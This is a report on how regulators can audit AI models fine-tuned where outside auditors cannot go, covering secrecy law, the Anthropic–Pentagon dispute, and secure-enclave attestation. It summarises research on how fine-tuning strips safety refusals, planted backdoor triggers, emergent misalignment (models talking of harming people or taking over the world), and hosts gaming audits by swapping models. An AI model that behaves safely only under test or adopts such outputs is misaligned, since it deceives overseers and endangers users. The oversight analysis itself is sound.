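# Overseeing AI models fine-tuned where outside auditors cannot go

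## Closed jurisdictions and the claims an auditor needs to check

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, usually specialised dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general-purpose language model on discharge letters, a bank on its fraud files, and a defence ministry on intelligence reports. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from nothing, and it lets an organisation use records that the original developer never saw. But it also produces a new model. Earlier safety tests by the developer or a government institute covered only the original, and fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when nobody intends it to. Someone therefore needs to check the new model, which is difficult when the law or the owner denies them access to the data and the machines.

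A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called weights. The program converts text into numbers, multiplies them through layers of weights, and outputs a probability for each possible next word (strictly, word fragment). To train the model, engineers feed it real text, measure how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*, where *L* is the error, ∇*L* its slope with respect to each weight, and η a small step size. Fine-tuning repeats this process on new text, starting from the weights of an already trained model. That starting model is called the base model, whether or not it has already had safety training.

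Engineers often fine-tune a model by freezing its base weights and training an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a block of weights *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin blocks, *B* (8,192 by 16) and *A* (16 by 8,192), so the new model computes with *W* + *BA*. Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as *W*. The owner can keep the adapter in a separate file, which makes the change easy to locate, or add *BA* into *W* and discard the adapter, which leaves a large file of numbers that looks much like the original.

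### A hospital model that a foreign regulator must judge

Suppose a hospital group in country A downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. The model has 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. The group fine-tunes the model on patient records, in its own data centre, to draft treatment summaries and answer clinicians' questions about drugs and doses. Hospitals in country B want to use the fine-tuned model too, and B's regulator must decide whether to allow this.

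Country A's law requires the records to stay in the country, and the data centre admits only the group's own staff. The group's lawyers suspect that the law may also cover the tuned weights, because models can memorise passages of their training text. The regulator in Country B therefore has only the base model, which anyone can download, and whatever the group chooses to send.

The hospital group is the host, the organisation or state that fine-tunes the model and controls the data and machines. The auditor is a person or body independent of the host that checks claims about the model. Here, that is the regulator or someone it appoints. Country A is a closed jurisdiction, a legal or organisational domain whose rules bar outside auditors from the data, the machines or both.

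### What is closed, and which rule closes it

"Closed" can refer to the data, the machines, the weights, the staff or the test results, and few hosts close all of them.

In a hospital system, the law mainly restricts access to the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health records in a special category that organisations may process only on listed grounds. The American health-privacy rules under HIPAA let a hospital show records to a "health oversight agency" without the patients' permission, but they define that agency as an American public authority or someone acting for one, so a foreign regulator would not qualify. The hospital's own security policy usually keeps outsiders off its machines, but the hospital can make exceptions. Staff can explain how they trained the model, and they can publish test scores as long as the scores reveal nobody's record. It is unclear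 whether they can share the model's weights, because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must look at each case.

Banks guard similar secrets, in some countries under harsher penalties. Under Article 47 of Switzerland's Banking Act, an employee who discloses client information faces up to three years in prison. A bank's home supervisor can still normally enter the premises, read files and question staff, but everyone else is shut out of both the inspection and its findings. The US Federal Reserve treats its examination reports as its own property, and with few exceptions a bank may not share one without permission. A foreign authority could therefore know that an inspection had taken place and never learn what the inspectors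 found.

A state can restrict data exports even when the host is willing to share the data. China's rules are unusually direct. Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids organisations and individuals in the country from giving data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" unless the competent Chinese authorities approve. Article 48 sets the fine at 100,000 to 1 million yuan, rising to 5 million where the consequences are serious, with separate fines for the managers responsible. Article 41 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021) repeats the ban for personal information.

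The ban's reach is less clear. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which, read literally, includes model weights and test logs as well as the patient records. But the ban covers only transfers to judicial or law enforcement bodies. A private testing firm is neither. A health regulator that can investigate and fine might be one, but the text does not specify. The law firm Jones Day observed in *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* that the law also did not state what activity would count as a transfer to such a body. Letting a foreign official question a model and read its answers arguably counts. Another firm, Gibson Dunn (2021), pointed out that the law names no approving authority and describes no approval procedure. Lawyers still treat the article as a serious obstacle. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy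 2025*, lists it as a blocking statute, the usual term for a law that forbids people to comply with a foreign authority's demands.

If an auditor is private and so falls outside Article 36, the ordinary export rules apply instead. In Creemers and Webster's translation, anyone sending personal information abroad needs a state security assessment, a certification or a standard contract (Article 38), and must tell each individual and obtain separate consent (Article 39). Medical and financial information counts as sensitive (Article 28). Organisations that handle large quantities of personal information must store it domestically and pass the state assessment before sending any of it abroad (Article 40). A hospital group with several million patients would find the consent rule alone hard to satisfy. State secrets and military data fall under separate rules.

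Europe has a similar but milder rule. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or administrative decision that orders an organisation to hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. The article expressly preserves the regulation's other grounds for transfer. So the regulator in country B could not compel a European hospital group to send records, but the group might still lawfully send some if one of those grounds applied. China's Article 36 has no such exception, so even the willing host may not hand over data without approval.

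A classified defence network restricts access to everything an outside auditor would examine. Secrecy law covers the documents, the machines stand in guarded rooms with little or no internet connection, and staff need a clearance to enter and may not describe what they saw. Test results are classified if they would reveal classified information. American rules also require material that incorporates classified information to carry that information's classification marking, and this probably applies to weights tuned on classified documents.

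European AI law does not open closed military and national security networks to outside auditors. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems that an organisation sells, deploys or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and it covers private contractors as well as ministries. It removes the documentation and testing duties that would otherwise give an outsider something to request, though it does not itself require secrecy. Because the exclusion is limited to systems used "exclusively" for these purposes, a system that also serves civilian purposes falls within the Act. For example, a military hospital that shared its model with civilian wards could not rely on the exclusion for the shared use.

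### The American military case

The US Department of Defense runs commercial frontier models on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls the models on GenAI.mil "military-tuned" but does not describe the tuning. The phrase could mean altered weights or standing instructions placed in front of an unaltered model, which is not fine-tuning, and a reader outside the department cannot tell which.

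Contract text published by Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, and obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, suggests that the department wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. A spokesperson told Biddle that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department and that the company had rejected the clause.

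The request is well documented, but it is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to it. Biddle's outlet, *The Intercept*, had asked for final contracts only, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. But a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with the same number as the disputed text. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the executed contract, then told the outlet some hours later to disregard the confirmation.

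Litigation between the department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has produced a much fuller account of what a developer can see after handing over a model. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a line of models for national-security users, on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded terms that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the department formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

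The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. A monitor attached to Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before it goes into use, giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance throughout the dispute, after 18 months of vetting, but the clearance did not let it observe its model in use.

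In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the department would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Lin dealt with backdoors mainly in the sense of remote access, which Anthropic undisputedly lacks. In machine learning, a backdoor can also mean behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and a lack of remote access does not rule that out. Lin remarked that the record contained no explanation of why the department's own testing would fail to find hidden biases, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

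On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one the other way in a parallel case under a different statute. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, as reported in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The statute covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a system, and the majority did not require a bad motive. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that took Anthropic's side in the case. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have confined the statute to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On 13 October Anthropic asked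 the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts' accounts of the facts are more compatible than their conclusions. Anthropic influences a model through training before deployment and through the contract, but does not control the model once it is deployed. The appeals court accepted that this kind of influence can be a security risk in itself, which is a problem for anyone hoping that developers will police what happens to their models. While the ruling stands, a developer that trains limits into a model and insists on them may give a defence customer lawful grounds to exclude that developer.

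### Four claims

In the Anthropic dispute, only the developer knew how it had made the model, and only the department knew how the model performed on military work. The regulator in country B starts out knowing neither, and it needs support for four separate claims before approving the hospital model.

The claim about origin covers which base model the hospital group started from, what data it used, and how it trained the model. The group might state that it started from a particular published file, trained a LoRA adapter on discharge letters from its own wards, and used nothing else. The regulator can look up the base model but not the letters, and even someone inside the data centre would find it hard to verify that the group used nothing else.

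Behaviour is how the model acts when tested, such as how often it gets a paediatric dose right or whether it refuses to help a caller who wants a lethal quantity of insulin. Black-box access, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers, is enough to measure this. The results hold for the questions in the test and may hold for similar ones. Country B may use different drug names and clinical guidelines, so a good score on country A's questions is less useful to country B's regulator than it may seem.

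An auditor also needs to check the host's claim that fine-tuning put nothing into the model that tests would miss. The obvious worry is a backdoor. For example, the model might recommend sound treatment until a note contains a certain phrase, then favour one manufacturer's drug. Hidden effects can also be accidental. A model might reproduce a real patient's history when a prompt happens to match the opening of that patient's file. Testing alone struggles to verify the claim because it covers every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-word triggers. Trying a million per second would take about four years, assuming the trigger was three words long and worked in any context. White-box access, which also lets the auditor measure the weights or the model's internal activity, may narrow the search, but it is the access closed jurisdictions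 are least inclined to grant.

The identity claim is that the model in use is the one the auditor checked. If the hospitals in B receive a copy of the weights, they can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the file the auditor examined. If they instead send questions over a network to the group's servers, the hash of a file on disk does not show which file the server has loaded. The model in use can also differ from the audited one without any deception. If the group retrains every month on new records, the certificate describes an old model after the first update.

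The claims support one another unevenly. If the identity claim is false, the evidence for the other three is about a different model. Solid evidence of origin makes a deliberate backdoor less likely, because someone would have had to plant it in the known data or procedure, but it does little to rule out accidental effects. Good behaviour is not evidence of the model's origin or of the absence of hidden effects.

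### Three kinds of host

How much the regulator can take on trust depends on the host. The hospital group may be willing to admit auditors but legally barred from doing so. If so, the problem is how to get accurate findings out of country A without releasing patient records. The regulator can give considerable weight to the group's signed statement, and the group's engineers will help design the test.

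A careless host can sign the same statement in good faith and be wrong. The data team may have included billing notes in the training set along with the letters, overwritten the log of the final run, or deployed last week's version because the file names were similar. Asking such a host more questions brings more sincere but mistaken answers, so the auditor needs measurements that do not depend on the host's memory.

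If the group hosting the model is deceptive, the regulator has reason to doubt its measurements. The group could submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell a different one. It could also train on records it had no right to use and, because it owns the building, the computers and the clocks, produce a log of a training run that never took place. The regulator can't rely on evidence the group could have fabricated, so useful evidence has to come from something outside the group's control, whether that is hardware, mathematics or a person with the authority to enter the site.

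A regulator in B cannot tell these kinds of host apart by their letters, because all three can send the same one. A willing host and a deceptive one can both truthfully write, "The law forbids us to show you the records." The host may not be the only party to worry about. Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when security organs need data for national security or a criminal investigation, so a state can have access to a data centre that a foreign auditor cannot enter. Hosts can also change, since a group that was willing when it signed the contract may have new owners, or a disappointing test result to hide, by the time the regulator asks again.

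## Why tests of the original model stop holding after fine-tuning

The regulator in country B can look up the results of the safety tests that the developer ran on the base model before publishing it, without asking the hospital group for anything. Many of these tests measure how often the model refuses requests it was trained to decline, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. If the refusal rate carried over to the hospital's version, the regulator could skip much of the work.

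Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that a model's safety before fine-tuning does not carry over. They took two models with safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and fine-tuned them on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. For Llama-2 they used Meta's recommended settings. Before and after a single pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The increases were somewhat smaller after training on Dolly, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2.

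Deliberate sabotage did far more damage than fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly. Ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But the Alpaca and Dolly results matter more for the willing host, because they show that a model can become less safe even when the organisation fine-tuning it does nothing wrong. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, so a retest on a few convenient categories could miss most of the damage.

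### Newer models, with very uneven results

The models from 2023 are out of date, but later ones have the same weakness. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 5,000 Dolly examples. A separate model scored the safety of its answers as training went on, and the score fell from about 5 to below 1.

They trained a second copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from that copy's weights. The difference, *V*, is a direction in weight space that points from the original model towards a harmful one. At each step *t* of the ordinary fine-tuning, they computed how far the weights had moved in that direction, ⟨*w*ₜ − *w*₀, *V*/‖*V*‖⟩. This number rose throughout, although the training data was benign. Movement towards a copy with extra safety training stayed near zero.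 The safety score fell only from 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest and collapsed afterwards, so a host that tested its model partway through such a run would have found little to worry about.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked examples from the Dolly dataset by how strongly each one pushed the model's weights in the harmful direction. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 71% of test questions after training on 1,000 of the riskiest examples, compared with 2.6% after training on 1,000 of the safest.

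*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a still more drastic result. A version of Llama 3.1 complied with none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning and with 67% after fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples. Using 5,000 examples raised that rate by only one percentage point. However, the researchers had done the safety training themselves, and a developer's much more extensive safety training may be harder to undo.

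Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, got almost the opposite result from ordinary data. Fine-tuning Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca examples raised its average harm score only from 1.01 to 1.13 on a scale of 1 to 5. They then built 1,000 examples to weaken refusals, and the score rose to 2.82. Smaller Llama and Qwen models reached 2.56 and 2.08. A content screen flagged none of the 1,000 examples, which shows that screening can miss data that undermines safety.

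Fine-tuning on versions of the same public dataset has removed about two-thirds of one model's refusals and almost none of another's. The experiments differ in their safety training, learning rates, number of passes and graders, and nobody can yet use a description of a fine-tuning run to predict how many refusals a model will lose. The regulator therefore needs a measurement of the hospital's own model.

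### Medicine, law and finance

Fine-tuning on specialised data is closer to what a regulator has to oversee. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used LoRA adapters to fine-tune small models on medical exam and research questions, legal cases and contracts, and financial questions and statements. It used training sets of 9,500 to 15,000 examples, then tested each model on 200 harmful requests. The table shows the share of these requests that two safety-trained models failed to refuse, averaged over three training runs.

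| Model | Before fine-tuning | After medicine | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

Every figure rose, by just under 4 points on average, which is much less than in the 2023 experiments. Fine-tuning on medicine did the most damage to both models. However, both models are very small, and any answer without a recognised refusal phrase counted as a failure, even if it would have been no use to a criminal.

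An earlier version of the study used the same way of counting and wrongly reported that Llama 3.2 1B collapsed after legal training, failing to refuse about 70% of requests. The model was refusing, but it wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the scoring program matched only straight ones. Paramkusham found the error by rescoring the saved answers, which an auditor who receives only a percentage from a closed site cannot do.

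Some published medical models are safer than the general models they were fine-tuned from, and others are less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Specialised law and finance models received some of the lowest scores on *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety benchmark for finance, medicine and law, but it does not compare them with their originals, which may already have scored poorly.

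General safety tests can also miss harmful behavior in the field a model was tuned for. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested public models that other groups had tuned. A medical version of Llama-2 complied with none of 100 general harmful requests when asked plainly, but with 29% of harmful medical ones. A finance version of Gemma-2 complied with 21% of the general requests and 72% of the harmful financial ones. The original models may have had some of this weakness too, but either way, rerunning the developer's general test would not have exposed it.

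### Why the host may notice nothing

If the training examples are discharge letters, the error *L* that fine-tuning reduces does not depend on whether the model still refuses to help a poisoner. Fine-tuning can therefore change the weights in ways that damage refusals without any sign of it in the training log. The hospital's own tests will probably also be about discharge letters, so they will show the improvement that the training was meant to produce.

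In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary LoRA adapter trained on medical exam questions scored slightly higher in medicine than a version trained to protect refusals, but its refusals were substantially weaker. A host choosing by exam score would pick the less safe model. Ordinary users might not notice the problem either, because a model's refusals of harmless requests can barely change. Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.0% of harmless requests before training on the dataset built by Wang, Hu and colleagues, and 3.5% afterward.

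Image generators can also become less safe while their quality improves. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on harmless pictures after researchers had modified them, by eleven methods, to stop producing nudity, violence and similar content. Measured image quality improved for all eleven, and the match between picture and prompt held steady or improved, but several models went back to producing the images they had learned to avoid. The methods RECE and UCE held up well, while FMN and AdvUnlearn did worst. When the fine-tuning used medical images instead of general photographs, ten of the eleven methods kept more of their safety, but FMN and AdvUnlearn were still at the bottom.

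### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals complies with requests it should decline. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a stranger failure, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then an OpenAI flagship, to write code with security holes. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model talked about harming people and taking over the world, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind.

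*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but framed as educational. The educational control suggests that the effect depended on how the examples presented the insecure code, not on the code alone.

Researchers have since disputed how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing results. Misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to those questions but 6% of responses to 48 questions fixed in advance. In their replication, Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete 240 unfinished sentences and compared each model trained on insecure code with a twin trained on secure code. One sentence began "If someone betrayed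 me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described a confrontation at gunpoint.

The effect did appear in GPT-4o. Of twelve open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is about the size of the hospital group's model. A single run without the effect at that size is therefore weak evidence that another run won't produce it.

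Training on reckless medical advice was much worse, and all twelve models tested became misaligned. This is partly because the training data overlaps with the test, since a model trained to endanger patients will naturally do badly on questions about human welfare. But 7 of the 12 also became less truthful on a general test. An honest hospital would not choose such data on purpose, but a deceptive one might, and a careless one could include bad advice without knowing it.

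Size may not protect a model when the training data is openly harmful. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. Its misalignment score on everyday questions about unrelated pictures rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. It scored 41.2 on text-only questions, so testing only in text would have understated the problem. The scores are based on the worst of three answers to each question, so they are a poor guide to typical behaviour.

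*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the form of misalignment also varies: training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on incorrect advice produces models that directly recommend harmful things. A single misalignment score would hide that difference. The evidence as a whole supports testing a fine-tuned model well outside its speciality, even if most models pass.

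### Keeping safety, or putting it back

The obvious precaution is to mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Before fine-tuning, 5.5% of the model's answers received the worst grade. Fine-tuning without safety examples raised the rate to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples reduced it to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%.

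Mixing in safety data can even make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. When Paramkusham added examples from a well-known set of preferred chatbot answers, the share of harmful requests that the two safety-trained models failed to refuse rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average, likely because the set consists mostly of helpful answers and contains few refusals. Results also varied widely between runs. Three finance versions of Gemma-2 that differed only in their random starting point failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of requests. A host could truthfully report that it had mixed in safety data and still have any of these three models.

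*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a better outcome, with harmful compliance staying near zero after benign fine-tuning. Its models had learned to reflect on safety from the first stage of training, and the researchers mixed about 30 of each model's earlier tuning examples into the new data. But the developer has to build in that early training, and a hospital group that downloads a finished model cannot add it.

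Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping fine-tuning early often prevents emergent misalignment, because models mostly learn the task before they become misaligned. In five of seven affected runs on insecure code, they could stop at a point where the model had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet misaligned. They found no such point in any run on reckless medical advice. They had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but training it at a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

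A model can also be repaired after fine-tuning, without further training. Chhabra and colleagues compared the base model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, took the average difference as a "refusal direction", and strengthened that direction in the fine-tuned model's weights. In the Gemma-2 finance model, compliance with harmful finance requests fell from 72% to 7%. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.3 points, though accuracy on one general reading test fell by 5 points. Compliance fell from 29% to 12% in the medical Llama-2 but hardly changed in the finance Llama-2, going from 8.5% to 7%.

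Some mitigations may only hide misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several such cases, including three mitigations that made misbehaviour rarer, but it still reappeared in particular contexts. Early stopping has a similar weakness. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, although the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did not.

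### Which of the four claims to check afresh

The fine-tuned model's behaviour needs testing again from the beginning, on medical requests as well as general ones. The new results hold only until the next monthly retraining or repair, since both change the weights.

Earlier evidence about the model's hidden behavior also stops holding after fine-tuning, and repeating the developer's tests does not replace it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to have a backdoor. In an ordinary test, it gave answers rated most harmful to 4.2% of harmful requests, not far from the original model's 1.8%. With the backdoor's trigger present, the rate was 63.3%. An auditor who can compare the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's may have a better chance of noticing such a change.

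Fine-tuning affects claims about the model's origin the least. Whatever the developer documented about making the base model is still true, so the hospital group only has to add evidence about its own data and training. Cryptographic proofs are one possible form of that evidence.

A fine-tuned model needs a new identity check, even where the old one still seems to pass. If the group keeps its LoRA adapter in a separate file, the base model's file is unchanged and its hash will match the one the developer published, but the doctors will be getting answers from a different model.

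## Testing a fine-tuned model inside a secure enclave

The regulator in country B wants to test the hospital group's model with its own questions, because B has its own drug names and dosing rules. If the group sends the regulator the weights, it may be exporting patient data. The regulator could instead send its questions to the group, but then the group can read them, and they may end up in next month's fine-tuning data, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other has good reason to withhold.

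The worry that test questions will leak is realistic. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 language models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a host that knows the questions can also cheat deliberately, by training a model to behave safely only on those tasks.

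Confidential computing, which protects data during processing, lets the regulator test the group's model inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. The group's weights and the regulator's questions go in, and only an agreed result comes out.

### From a key in the chip to a signed score

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The company that owns the computer never learns these numbers. If they leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, someone could forge the signatures that every later step relies on.

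When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data, and the chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. The processor still has to decrypt the weights to multiply them, because methods that compute directly on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The enclave therefore disables debugging tools, which could otherwise expose the decrypted numbers.

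Large language models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate chips from the main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with its own confidential mode. In this mode, the weights travel to the GPU encrypted, and the GPU decrypts them inside its protected memory.

Encryption hides the regulator's questions from the owner of the machine but not from the program inside the enclave, which could send them to the host. So the regulator needs to know which program is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software, from the firmware through the operating system to the test application, is hashed by the layer before it, which then hands over control. Changing one line of code in any layer changes that layer's hash.

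The regulator then sends the enclave a fresh random number. The chip puts this number and the hashes into a report and signs it. This signed report is the attestation. Without the random number, a dishonest host could replay an old report from a day when the machine was running the right software. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at start-up. Only that enclave can read what the regulator encrypts with this key.

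Next the regulator checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hashes with the values it expected. If everything matches, it encrypts its test and sends it to the enclave. The hospital group makes the same checks before it sends the encrypted weights, so neither side has to take the other's word that the enclave is sound.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the last steps. The enclave decrypts the model, the test program and the test questions, and hashes each of them. It runs the test in a sandbox, which stops a malicious model or test program from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and produces a single overall result. The enclave then signs a statement containing that result, the hashes of the model and the test materials, and the hashes of its own software, and publishes it in a public log. Anyone can use the log to see what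 score the model with a given hash got on the test with a given hash, but the log doesn't reveal the model's weights or the test questions.

The log also makes it harder to test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a developer that did this with 27 private versions on a public leaderboard. The hospital group can't hide repeated attempts, because the regulator has to supply the encrypted test for each one.

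### Why outsiders need to be able to rebuild the software

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. If the hospital group supplies both the test software and the list of expected hashes, a match proves only that the enclave is running the group's software. The regulator needs to connect the hash to source code it can read.

A reproducible build links the software's source code to its hash. Normally, two people who compile the same source code can get slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date. With a reproducible build, they get identical files and therefore the same hash. The regulator can rebuild the software itself or leave the job to a university or another firm. Honest rebuilders all get the same hash, so any one of them can expose a substituted program by publishing a hash that doesn't match it.

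Someone still has to read and understand the source code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) stresses that attestation cannot guarantee that software has no vulnerabilities or backdoors. An enclave with remote login left on would pass every hash check, and an administrator could then log in and change the program.

Intel and AMD also do not publish the lowest layer of their processors' software, so everyone has to trust them for it. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because a chipmaker signs the attestation anyway, and because every customer gets the same unpublished layer, so a host cannot alter it to deceive a particular auditor.

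The host may also want to hide some of its own code, such as the program that runs its model. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting the host black out sensitive passages while a checking tool confirms that they call only functions from an approved list, which contains mathematical operations and nothing that can send data out of the enclave. This protects the test questions but does not show that the hidden code treats them and doctors' questions alike, so the regulator should insist that the same code, with the same hash, also runs the model in daily use.

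### Connecting the score to the model that doctors use

Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may be tempted to swap models between the test and the launch, since the version that scores best on safety may not sell best. The published hash lets hospitals that hold a copy of the weights check for a swap by looking for their copy's hash in the log.

If doctors use the model over a network, Schnabl and colleagues propose running it in an enclave in daily use as well. That enclave fetches the audit statement from the log, hashes the weights the group loads, and stops if the result differs from the hash in the statement. With each answer, it can return a signed statement that links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit score. A doctor who receives dangerous advice could later prove to the regulator that the audited model gave it. The hash check also catches a host that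 loads an older version by mistake.

The hash has to cover any separate LoRA adapter and any standing instructions placed before the doctors' questions, because these change the answers without changing the base weights. A test that runs automatically in an enclave is fairly easy to repeat after each monthly retraining.

A test in an enclave gives strong evidence for the identity claim and reasonable evidence for the behaviour claim, but it does not show what the group trained the model on. Hosts can also run the training itself in an attested enclave, which is a separate technique.

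### Attestable Audits, on ordinary processors

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a working version of their protocol on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and compressed its weights to 4 bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summarisation and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

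| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

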